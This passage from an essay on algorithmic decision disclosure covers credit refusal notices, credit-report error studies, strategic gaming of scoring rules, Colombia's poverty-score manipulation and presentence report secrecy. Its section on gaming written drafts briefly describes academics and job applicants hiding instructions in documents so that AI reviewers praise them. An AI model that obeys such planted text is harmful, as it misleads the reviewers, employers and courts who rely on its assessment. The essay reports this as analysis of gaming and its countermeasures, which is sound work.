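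The bureau followed with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which dealt with lenders that choose their reasons from a checklist. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves a space for others, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the list if it wasn't the real one. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or what the person bought. The FTC had alleged in 2008 that the card company CompuCredit reduced limits for customers who used their cards at places such as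 pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau considered guidance that went beyond the law invalid, and thought it should reissue even lawful guidance only if doing so would reduce the burden on companies.

The withdrawal didn't change what lenders must tell applicants. The circulars were never binding, and the rules they relied on are in the commentary on Regulation B, which was still in place in August 2026. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. A lender still breaks the rules if it ticks the closest box on a form when that box doesn't give the real reason. But lenders no longer have official examples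 of how specific their explanations must be when they use an AI model, and applicants have less reason to expect federal enforcement.

The argument has since moved to other regulators. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticized AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for ignoring the risk that algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Colorado is going further than federal law. From January 2027, banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). This would have helped Aisha by showing her that the data included a car loan she had already paid off.

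### How many people find a mistake

The FTC measured the accuracy of credit reports in a 2012 study, which Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described to a Senate subcommittee the following year. Trained assistants helped 1,001 people review 2,968 credit reports and encouraged them to dispute any error that might matter. If a bureau then changed a report, the researchers obtained a new score. Glenn Rodríguez couldn't get this kind of rerun before his parole hearing.

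| What happened | People | Share of all participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found a possible error that might matter and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | About 50 | 5% |

Most disputes led to a correction, but only about one in five people who filed a dispute moved to a tier where loans would probably be cheaper. The FTC found that only about 1 person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and 1 in 250 had a change of more than 100.

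The study counted any change as a confirmed error, which may have inflated the count, since bureaus sometimes delete accurate entries they can't verify. As with risk scores, though, participants had little reason to dispute errors that helped them, so the count may also have missed some. Participants also had an assistant beside them, unlike most people who have just received a refusal letter.

More recent figures cover complaints rather than errors. The CFPB received about 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and 5.8 million in 2025, or 88 percent of all its complaints that year, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Errors in credit reports did not necessarily rise at the same rate. In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the increase in complaints partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for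 people, some of them about accurate entries. It no longer considers the data a reliable picture of consumers' experiences.

The outcomes of complaints have changed too. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of them in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025. Equifax, which had just signed a legal agreement with the CFPB to improve how it handled disputes, showed no similar drop. The timing suggests that pressure from the regulator mattered, since the new administration was cutting back the CFPB's work in those months. But the bureaus blame a surge in illegitimate complaints, and the CFPB says companies have defined "closed with relief" differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

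Staffing is part of the problem. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items, or roughly 222,000 per worker. If they had handled every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each.

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, had everything the law is supposed to give someone in her position. She could see that her report listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan, knew that it had lowered her credit score by about 85 points, and had documents to prove the mistake. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, after which all three bureaus said they had verified that the debt was hers. When she tried again with a letter from the loan's account manager, TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the letter came from her. She sued in January 2026.

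Consumers and credit bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute took place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 percent of consumers said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax's records confirmed this in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion's in about 30 percent, while Experian confirmed more earlier disputes than consumers reported. The CFPB is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed the entry first, which could allow a bureau with poor records to turn away people who have.

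### Showing borrowers their scores

In June 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO score, the most familiar American credit score, on its website. The page also gave two reason codes. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 of these borrowers, whose average age was 25. Sallie Mae randomly chose about 90 percent of them to receive emails with a link to the page. The rest could look at the page but received no emails about it.

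Most people ignored the offer. In the first year, 48 percent of those sent emails opened at least one, and 21.4 percent looked at the page. The emails raised the share who looked by 8.1 percentage points.

| Outcome after one year | Effect of sending emails | Estimated effect on people who looked because of the emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had a payment at least 30 days late | 0.7 percentage points lower | 9.0 percentage points lower |
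| FICO score | 0.7 points higher | 8.2 points higher |
| Had a score above 620, a common cut-off for mortgages | 0.4 percentage points higher | 5.1 percentage points higher |

Without the emails, about 175 of every 1,000 people would have had a late payment, and the emails reduced that number by about seven. The last column attributes the whole reduction to the extra 8.1 percent of people who looked at the page because of the emails (0.7 ÷ 0.081 is about 8.6, and the unrounded figures give 9.0). This assumes that the emails changed behavior only by getting people to look at the page. An email from a lender might also remind someone to pay a bill, so the middle column is safer.

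Borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638 benefited most. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. The effect on late payments faded during the second year and was no longer statistically significant by the end, although the small gain in scores largely lasted.

The reasons on the page may have mattered less than the score itself. About 30 percent of borrowers saw a reason they could not directly change, such as how long they had held their accounts. Late payments fell even among people who saw no reason they could act on. In a survey that fewer than 1 percent of the borrowers completed, people who had been sent emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but they knew no more about good financial habits. Most people already knew to pay on time, but they seem to have learned that their own credit was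 worse than they thought.

Similar messages don't always help. *Nudging credit scores in the field* reports an American experiment with text reminders. People with middling scores paid more reliably, but their scores didn't improve, and the scores of people who started high went down.

### What carries over to a written draft

The FICO experiment measured whether people managed their debts better, so it is evidence about recourse. It didn't test whether anyone corrected an error or overturned a refusal. Borrowers could also check a new score on the same scale every quarter to see whether their efforts had worked. A litigant who reads a draft ruling on a contract dispute has nothing comparable to improve. The closest parallel is a decision that is made repeatedly, such as parole, where someone could use the reasons for one refusal to prepare for the next hearing.

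The low readership is more relevant, though a litigant with a hearing next week has a much stronger reason to read a draft than a student has to check a credit score. Sallie Mae had to put the score behind a login for privacy reasons, and some people dropped out at each extra step. A court that wants people to respond should send them the draft itself if it can do so securely.

Reason codes are harder to apply to AI drafts. They depend on scoring thousands of applicants on the same factors, so that the lender can subtract one person's points from an average. A draft ruling has no average litigant to compare against. Checking the facts is much easier to adapt. Researchers could repeat the FTC's study with asylum summaries. Trained assistants would go through each summary with the applicant and correct the mistakes, and a second caseworker would decide from the corrected version. This would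 show how many errors the summaries contained and how many affected the decision.

Regulation B also has a rule for lenders that combine a score with human judgment, the closest parallel in credit to a judge reading a machine's draft. If the applicant fails on the score, the reasons for refusal must come from the score. If the applicant passes but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a gray area and the officer refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A judge who reads a draft before forming a view is in something like the gray area, so the same rule would require the judge to disclose what came from the draft. But a judge has no cut-off like the lender's to show which stage produced the decision.

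Congress could have timed credit notices differently. When an employer plans to reject someone because of a background report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give that person a copy before the rejection is final. A lender has 30 days to decide and could do the same. Sheppard needed the error removed to qualify for a house, so an explanation after the refusal would have come too late for that purchase.

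## When disclosure lets people game the system

Companies and public agencies often say they have to keep a formula secret because people who knew it would game it. This risk depends on which facts people can change, how much money or effort that takes, and whether they learn the whole formula or only their own result.

### A model of gaming

Suppose a school notices that children from homes with many books do better in class, and starts counting books when it admits pupils. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a simple model. A decision-maker publishes a rule, f. A person with features x sees the rule and can change those features at a cost, c. The person picks the new features, x′, that leave them best off:

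x′ = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

The rule gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. A rejected person therefore changes their features only if the burden of doing so is less than that gain. The decision-maker expects this and looks for the rule that will still sort people correctly by their original features.

Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose true score is at least 600. A loan is worth $400 to each applicant, and applicants can inflate their scores for $10 a point without becoming more likely to repay. Anyone less than 40 points short of the pass mark will pay to reach it. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 600, people with true scores from 561 to 599 will get loans they shouldn't. The lender can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 639.

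| True score | Pass mark of 600 | Pass mark of 639 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 560 or less | Refused | Refused |
| 561 to 599 | Pays $10 to $390 and gets a loan | Refused |
| 600 to 638 | Approved at no cost | Pays $10 to $390 and gets a loan |
| 639 or more | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

The higher pass mark sorts everyone correctly, but people who deserved loans all along now have to spend money to reach it. If there were one applicant at each score from 600 to 638, those 39 people would spend $7,800 in total, or $200 each on average. If nobody had known the rule, the lender could have kept the pass mark at 600 and these applicants would have spent nothing. This is the best argument for secrecy, and it is more about protecting honest applicants than catching dishonest ones.

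The lender's solution also fails if gaming costs some applicants more than others, because no single pass mark then sorts everyone correctly. Suppose half the applicants can raise their scores for $10 a point and the other half have to pay $20. The $20 group will pay only if they are less than 20 points short, so with a pass mark of 639 the lender refuses those with true scores from 600 to 619, who deserve loans. Lowering the pass mark to 619 would let them in, but it would also let in people from the $10 group with true scores from 580 to 599, who should be refused.

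In practice, the lender would also have to estimate what gaming costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. They also show that no efficient method can solve the problem for costs in general, assuming that P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

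### Gaming and real improvement

The example assumed that applicants raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If they had raised their scores by paying off debts, those who moved from 561 to 600 would have become borrowers the lender wanted, and raising the pass mark would have shut them out. Similarly, a school that counted hours of reading instead of books might be glad if parents gamed its rule by having their children read more.

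*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule can encourage the right kind of effort. Suppose a lender rewards people for having less card debt. A borrower can reduce their visible debt by $1,000 by repaying that amount, or by paying a $30 fee to move it to an account the lender can't see. Both improve the score equally, and moving the debt is cheaper however much weight the lender gives to it, so no rule based on visible card debt alone can make repayment the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that no rule will get people to make the effort the evaluator wants if they can swap it for some other effort that improves their measurements more.

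The lender could solve this problem by seeing the hidden account, but not by keeping the rule secret, since most borrowers can guess that debt counts against them. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that, in their model, a simple linear rule can encourage the right effort whenever any reasonable rule can, as they explain in a short summary, *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*. A linear rule is also the easiest kind to explain.

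Their model assumes that people know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand the rule or how one fact affects another. A loan applicant with a short list of reason codes is closer to this position, and may work hard on something that hardly affects the decision.

### One person's draft or the whole rule

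These models describe a rule that people know before they act, which is different from seeing only the draft in their own case. People who see their draft after the decision can't game that decision, though they may apply again or tell others what they learned. If they see it a week before, most of the facts are already fixed. A defendant can't reduce their number of past arrests in that week, but can point out that two of the arrests listed belong to somebody else.

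A single draft also says little about the rule behind it. Many drafts together can reveal it completely. Suppose a credit score starts from a fixed number and changes with late payments and the share of card limits in use. An adviser has three clients:

| Client | Late payments | Share of limits in use | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 20% | 680 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 640 |
| C | 1 | 50% | 610 |

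A and B differ only in one late payment, so a late payment lowers the score by 40 points. B and C differ by 30 percentage points of card use, so each percentage point lowers the score by 1 point. A's score must therefore start from 700, and the adviser can use these figures to calculate anyone's score.

A linear formula with k factors has k + 1 unknown numbers, and k + 1 exact scores are generally enough to find them. If COMPAS were a linear formula based only on the 21 answers in Eric Loomis's report, 22 defendants who shared their answers and raw scores could work out the weights. If it used all 137 questions, it would take 138 defendants.

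Those are minimums. The defendants would have to differ in enough ways, because if everyone with an early first arrest was also unemployed, no number of cases would separate the two effects. COMPAS reports a band from 1 to 10 instead of a raw score, so each case only narrows the range of possible weights. An approval or refusal alone gives even less information. If a human adjusts the result, the adviser has to estimate the weights statistically, and halving the error usually takes about four times as many cases.

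An individual rarely learns enough from their own scores to game the system. Someone who applies for a loan twice in a year has two scores, but most of their facts will be the same both times. A law firm or credit repair company can combine results from hundreds of clients. Limiting how many queries each person can make doesn't prevent this, because the firm can divide its questions among its clients.

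Some agencies want to compromise by showing people their own scores but not the formula. This prevents most individuals from learning the rule, but large firms that handle many cases can still learn it and sell what they know. Publishing the formula would at least give everyone the same information. Poorer people can sometimes benefit from the compromise too, because a public defender's office also handles many cases and could use what it learned to help clients who couldn't afford an expert.

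An agency could change its formula regularly so that the firms' knowledge of it goes out of date. But each new version responds only to the gaming that the last one produced, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) warns that the process may never settle down or may settle on a bad rule.

### Colombia's poverty score

The largest documented case of gaming after disclosure comes from Colombia, where the government gave officials the formula for a poverty score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studies this case.

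In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing poor households about their housing, utilities, education and income. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

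Camacho and Conover had records for about 18 million people in urban areas, covering 1994 to 2003. Without manipulation, about as many people should have scored just above the cutoff of 47 as just below it. Until 1997 there was no clear jump at the cutoff. From 1998 many more people scored just below it than just above, and the gap grew over the following years. National household surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from looking poor, showed no such gap. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

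Much of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than applicants, did the cheating. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods in a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them fell below the cutoff. In most places the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers used to calculate the score. The gap at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests some politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

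The timing makes it likely that the formula helped them, but the study has no comparison group of towns that didn't receive it. Public understanding of the eligibility rules was also changing. Early on, many Colombians thought that just having an interview made them eligible, and some local politicians held more interviews around elections. As people learned that they needed a low score, politicians had more reason to supply one.

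Colombia is therefore weak evidence against showing people their own scores. The government gave the formula to the people who controlled the data, who could use it without changing anybody's behavior. The closest parallel in an AI-assisted decision would be a probation officer who adjusts the answers on a questionnaire until the risk score matches the sentence the officer wants. Hiding the score from the defendant wouldn't prevent this, and a defendant whose answers the officer had made worse would be the most likely to object. But Colombian families had no reason to report scores that officials had lowered, so catching those would have taken an audit.

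The government switched to a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new system too. People can often guess what a formula rewards from the questions alone. In an earlier version of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues describe a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. The question led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, though nobody had told them that a television would make them look richer.

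### A test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in Nairobi that directly measured what happens when people learn a rule. They built a phone app modeled on Kenya's digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to based partly on how people use their phones. More than 1,500 people installed it. The app recorded activity such as calls and texts, but not their content, and paid people each week based on that data.

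In some weeks the app paid people to change one behavior, for example by sending more texts. This showed how easy each behavior was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours.

In other weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly decided whether the user would see the formula. Users who saw it got a plain description and an interactive calculator. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) give one such formula in an online appendix: a fixed 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

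They also randomly varied the kind of formula. The standard one picked whatever best predicted income when nobody was trying to look rich. It rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts, because high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust formula took into account how easily people could change each behavior. In the researchers' model, small changes are cheap and larger ones become steadily more expensive, so the expected change is the payment per action divided by a cost figure:

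- Standard formula: 0.395 cents per text ÷ 0.035 = about 11 fewer texts
- Standard formula: 0.625 cents per call ÷ 0.48 = about 1.3 more calls

Texts were therefore unreliable once people knew the formula. The robust version cut the penalty for each outgoing text by almost three quarters, but the reward for each call by only about an eighth.

The table shows the typical gap between what people were paid and what they should have received given their actual characteristics, averaged over all the targets.

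| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard formula 23 percent less accurate. If a lender replaced a secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one, its error would rise by only 9.3 percent, from $3.78 to $4.13. The robust design therefore avoided more than half of the accuracy lost to disclosure.

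These percentages may not apply to a real lender. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, so for those two targets, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the original formula. The experiment's rewards were also much smaller than what is at stake in a mortgage or a prison sentence, and it gave people a calculator, which few lenders would do.

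Secrecy also had a drawback. Across all the targets, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded when people knew only what kind of person the app was meant to identify, compared with 75.4 percent when they saw the formula. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but people seem to have kept trying to game the secret formula and mostly guessed wrong. A borrower who sincerely wanted to improve would have the same difficulty knowing what to change.

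People also differed in how well they could game the formula. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th, the same ratio as in the loan example, where no pass mark could sort everyone correctly. People who described themselves as good with technology had only a small advantage of about 9 percent, so a lender couldn't easily predict who would be best at gaming the formula.

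### Borrowing a stranger's credit history

American borrowers can raise their credit scores by paying to join a stranger's credit card account, a practice known as piggybacking. A cardholder can name someone else as an authorized user, who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. The account's history then appears on that person's credit report. Companies sell places on old, well-managed accounts.

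*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, simulated the effect of piggybacking on credit scores and found that people near the bottom of its 100-point scale gained about 7 to 10 points. The published version (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013) concluded that piggybacking may help borrowers get credit they wouldn't otherwise have qualified for. ProSight, a finance industry body, calls the practice a significant challenge for lenders, although it isn't technically illegal.

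Nobody needed the exact formula for the FICO score to come up with this. Fair Isaac doesn't publish it, but it's common knowledge that a long record of paying on time helps, and borrowers learn much the same thing from reason codes. Knowing the weights would only help a buyer choose between accounts.

Lenders can't ignore all of these accounts, because Regulation B requires them to consider the ones that belong to a spouse. As Avery and colleagues explain, card companies generally report all authorized users without saying which are spouses, so a scoring model can't distinguish a spouse from a stranger who paid to be added. The obvious remedy is for card companies to report the relationship. As with the hidden card debt, the lender needs better information about the borrower more than it needs to keep information from the borrower.

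### Gaming a written draft

People have already tried to game AI systems that read documents. In 2025 some academics hid instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise them, and some job applicants hid similar text in their résumés. Both groups could do this without seeing a draft, because they only had to suspect that a machine would read what they sent. A court can check a filing for hidden text before giving it to the machine. In a lawsuit the other side also has a strong incentive to check, but an asylum claim or a benefits application has no opposing lawyer to do so.

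Gaming is harder to define when nothing is hidden. A lawyer might repeat a helpful fact in every section so that the summary includes it, or write a paragraph that the machine can copy into a ruling. Lawyers have long written this way for busy judges and clerks. It seems fair to call it gaming when the wording changes the machine's draft but gives a careful human reader no reason to change their mind. Arcuschin and colleagues found that some language models approved more or fewer loans depending on how formally the applicant wrote. An applicant who had a chatbot make their letter more formal would be gaming such a model, because the new wording doesn't change their ability to repay. Adding a missing payslip would improve the decision, because it gives the model relevant evidence about the applicant's income.

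It's unclear how many drafts someone would need to learn a language model's habits. There is no short list of weights to solve for, and the same file can produce different drafts on different runs. But a firm may not need the court's drafts. It can buy access to models from the same companies that supply Learned Hand, test ten versions of a brief and file the one that gets the best response. A person without a lawyer could do this too, but would be less able to judge whether that version was legally sound. Keeping the court's drafts secret would do little to stop either of them.

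A court's standing instructions to the machine apply to every case, so they are more useful to someone trying to game it than what the judge types about a particular case. If the standing instructions told the machine to begin with the three main arguments in each brief, lawyers would soon write briefs with exactly three arguments. A court could disclose the judge's instructions for a particular case, which matter most to the people in that case, and let an independent auditor inspect the standing ones.

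Disclosure can also expose gaming. If one side's unsupported claim appears in the draft as an established fact, the other side can point this out before the judge relies on the claim. That works only if both sides see the draft and have time to reply.

### When gaming justifies secrecy

The legal debate starts from the same problem as Hardt's model. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe moves and countermoves in credit, hiring, policing and corporate reputation. An algorithm uses something easy to measure in place of something hard to measure, people change their behavior in response, and the algorithm's owner then changes the algorithm. The law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. So gaming isn't simply a harm that an agency has to prevent regardless of the other effects.

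In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg are more skeptical of the case for secrecy. In an earlier draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), they credited Bambauer and Zarsky with one of the few serious analyses of gaming but thought it hadn't examined in much depth when disclosure would cause gaming. They argue that disclosure is a problem only if a measurement is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people can easily change it, and the change would lead to a wrong decision. The table applies these conditions to some of the facts that machines use.

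| Fact the machine uses | Can the person change it? | Would the change cause a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age or past convictions | No | Doesn't arise |
| Paying bills on time | Yes, with effort | Usually not, because the lender wants people to do this |
| Number of texts sent | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
| Age of a stranger's card account | Yes, for a fee | Yes |
| Attitudes expressed in an interview | Yes, if they know which answers count | Often |
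| Facts in an asylum summary | They can correct or add to them | Not if the new facts are true |

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is possible in fewer situations than agencies and companies suggest. People can rarely alter a database, so to game a decision they usually have to change their behavior. A complicated model makes it harder to know which behavior to change.

Secrecy is easier to defend when people are trying to avoid detection. If a tax authority published exactly how it chooses returns to audit, cheats could use that information to avoid an audit. But it could still tell someone why it had adjusted their tax bill without revealing how it chose their return. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that an agency with a good reason to hide part of a system can usually disclose other important parts.

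Agencies and companies also have reasons to exaggerate the risk of gaming. Secrecy costs them less than collecting better data or building a rule that is harder to game, and it makes their mistakes harder to find. The method that Björkegren and colleagues developed can help check such claims, because it can estimate how much disclosure would reduce accuracy before anyone discloses the formula. An agency would need to know how easily people can change each fact the formula uses, which it could measure in a small experiment. A regulator could reasonably ask any agency that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy to estimate the loss of accuracy.

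Audits are another alternative. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues for adding the risk of an audit to models like Hardt's. In the loan example, suppose the lender checks a quarter of approved applicants, and anyone it catches with an inflated score loses the $400 loan and pays a $1,200 penalty. Gaming then brings an average gain of $300 (0.75 × $400) and an average penalty of $300 (0.25 × $1,200). Inflating the score also costs money, so applicants would lose on average by doing it, and the lender could publish a pass mark of 600 and keep it there. This works only if the lender can tell an inflated score from a real one, and if it can lawfully punish the inflation, which is doubtful for piggybacking.

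Disclosure can have drawbacks even when nobody games the system. Burk (2021) argues that scores used in law have harmful social effects beyond inaccuracy, and that transparency could make some of them worse. This might happen if people who know what a score counts start to arrange their lives around it. A parolee might turn down a good job in another town because moving would lose them points. That is a reason to choose carefully what a score counts, but a parolee who doesn't know the rule could lose the same points without getting to choose.

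Defendants could game only part of the COMPAS questionnaire. They can't change their past arrests after learning how much each one counts, so the risk of gaming gives Northpointe no reason to hide those weights. But a defendant who knew in advance how interview questions about attitudes were scored could give the answers that lead to a low score. The company could publish the weights for facts from official records and show each defendant the effect of their interview answers after the interview. Lawyers with many clients would eventually work out the interview weights, so the company would have to change those questions from time to time or rely on them less.

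## Whether secrecy keeps advice candid

Courts and agencies also defend secrecy on the ground that advisers write more frankly when the person they are writing about won't read the result. Federal presentence reports are a good test of this claim because judges used to withhold most of them from defendants and now have to share them. People who write presentence reports also have more reason than most advisers to hold back. *Supervising Sentencing* (O'Leary, 2024) reports that in nearly every state, the officers who supervise people on probation and parole also write the presentence reports. An officer who recommends a long sentence may later need the defendant's cooperation.

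### How defendants came to see the report

Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs sentencing in federal courts. The table follows the history in Garland's *United States of America v. Jerry McIlwain* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| Amendment | The report | The officer's recommended sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | The judge may show the defense all or part of it | Not mentioned |
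| 1974 | The judge must show it if the defendant asks | Secret |
| 1983 | The defendant and the lawyer get it without asking | Secret |
| 1994 | They get it at least 35 days before sentencing | Disclosed, unless a local rule or an order in the case withholds it |

In 1966 most federal judges still refused to show defendants their presentence reports, although England and California already gave every defendant a copy, according to the drafting committee's notes in *Rules of Criminal Procedure Rule 32*. According to Dubois (1981), in *Disclosure of Presentence Reports in the United States District Courts*, opponents of disclosure predicted that confidential sources would stop talking to probation officers, that defendants would dispute so much of each report that sentencing would drag on, and that people who had read an officer's opinion of them would be harder to supervise.

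The rule now gives defendants 14 days to object to a draft in writing. The officer can then investigate further and revise the report, and must send the judge any remaining objections at least a week before sentencing. The judge must rule on each disputed point or find that it won't affect the sentence. A defendant can therefore get a mistake corrected before it shapes the judge's first impression. Officers still leave out confidential sources, some diagnoses and anything that might put someone in danger. A judge who relies on such information must summarize it for both sides and let them comment.

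### What the 1980 study found

Fennell and Hall (1980), in *Due Process at Sentencing*, examined how the 1974 version of the rule was working. They interviewed judges and probation officials in 20 district courts and sent questionnaires to every chief probation officer, a random sample of judges and a selection of ordinary officers.

Dubois, who summarized their findings, reports that the predicted harms had mostly not appeared. About three quarters of the chief probation officers said their districts had not lost a significant amount of information through disclosure. Several thought the reports had improved, because officers now left out claims they hadn't verified. Of the 94 judges who answered a question about delay, 70 had seen no significant change in how long sentencing took, 17 thought it took longer and 7 thought it was quicker.

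The study also found that defendants in 57 of 92 districts could read both the facts and the officer's assessment of their character. Officers who shared these assessments reported better cooperation from people on probation, who appreciated an honest appraisal. Defense lawyers came to respect the officers more and attacked their opinions less.

The study has serious limits as a test of candor, though. It asked officials for their impressions and didn't compare reports from before and after the change. A chief officer might notice that reports had become shorter, but not that a defendant's sister had decided to keep something to herself. The districts that shared the assessments had also chosen to do so, perhaps because their officers minded sharing them less.

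Disclosure was also patchy. In 28 districts, the defense usually didn't get the report until the day of sentencing. Only 13 districts gave it to both the defendant and the lawyer before that day in at least 90 percent of cases. Many defendants may have barely had time to read the report, which could explain why disclosure did little harm. The rules committee cited these figures when it made disclosure automatic in 1983.

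In some districts, officers used the secret parts of their reports for things they didn't want the defense to see. Dubois describes the result as two reports in one, with a bland account of the facts for the defendant and a livelier mixture of fact, inference and innuendo for the judge. So officers did write more frankly in private, as defenders of secrecy argue they would, but nobody outside the court could check some of what they wrote. About a third of the information that officers withheld as confidential came from their contacts with law enforcement. Dubois considers such information crucial to sentencing but often inaccurate.

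### Why many courts still hide the recommendation

The 1980 study couldn't show what would happen if defendants saw the officer's recommended sentence, because about 70 percent of judges never disclosed it. Candor was only part of one influential argument for keeping it secret. In 1981 Gerald Tjoflat, who chaired the federal judges' committee on probation, told the Senate that a recommendation is a judgment and not a fact, and that if defendants saw it, judges might have to explain why they hadn't followed it. The American Bar Association wanted courts to disclose recommendations, but Congress sided with Tjoflat (Mills, 2013, *United States of America v. Alan Laughlin*).

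Disclosing the recommendation has been the default since 1994, but many districts have opted out. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Local Criminal Rule 32*, for example, keeps the recommendation confidential but forbids it to contain any fact missing from the report. If it does contain one, the court must disclose that fact before relying on it.

Ollie Peterson's case shows why knowing the facts may not be enough. Peterson had robbed a bank to pay a drug dealer and had seven earlier robbery convictions. The report he received described a loving mother and a middle-class neighborhood. In the secret recommendation, the officer found it "extraordinarily troublesome" that his background was so unlike a typical career offender's. The judge read this passage aloud while explaining the sentence, and added that a good childhood might count against Peterson because it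 made his crimes harder to excuse. His lawyer hadn't known that such recommendations contained any reasoning. The judge then sentenced Peterson to 168 months.

In *United States v. Ollie Peterson*, Flaum (2013), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld Peterson's sentence. Unlike the defendant in *Gardner*, Peterson had seen every fact the officer relied on, so keeping the officer's recommendation secret didn't violate due process. But Flaum accepted that Peterson's lawyer could have responded more precisely to the officer's reading of those facts if it had been disclosed. The court suggested that judges consider sharing recommendations, since hiding them can create the appearance of "a secret tilt in the government's favor".

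A few weeks later, Mills, a federal trial judge in Springfield, Illinois, declined the suggestion. Officers there moved between writing reports and supervising people, so one who recommended a sentence might search the same person's home ten years later. Mills thought disclosure would make this work more dangerous and the recommendations less candid. The opinion cites 68 threats or acts of intimidation against probation officers in 2012, but doesn't link any of them to a disclosed recommendation. Mills also expected that replies to the recommendations would delay sentencing by weeks or months.

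In *United States of America v. Jerome Jeter* (2014), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave similar reasons and compared an officer's advice to a law clerk's. The judge had disclosed a recommendation once before, and the defense lawyer had used it to challenge the officer's advice. The judge treated this as a bad experience, although disclosure is largely meant to give the defense a chance to disagree. The judge also compared the undisclosed recommendation with Jeter's report and found that it added one fact, an estimate that the drugs had a street value of about $4,000. Jeter learned of the estimate only because the judge made that comparison and mentioned the figure in a footnote.

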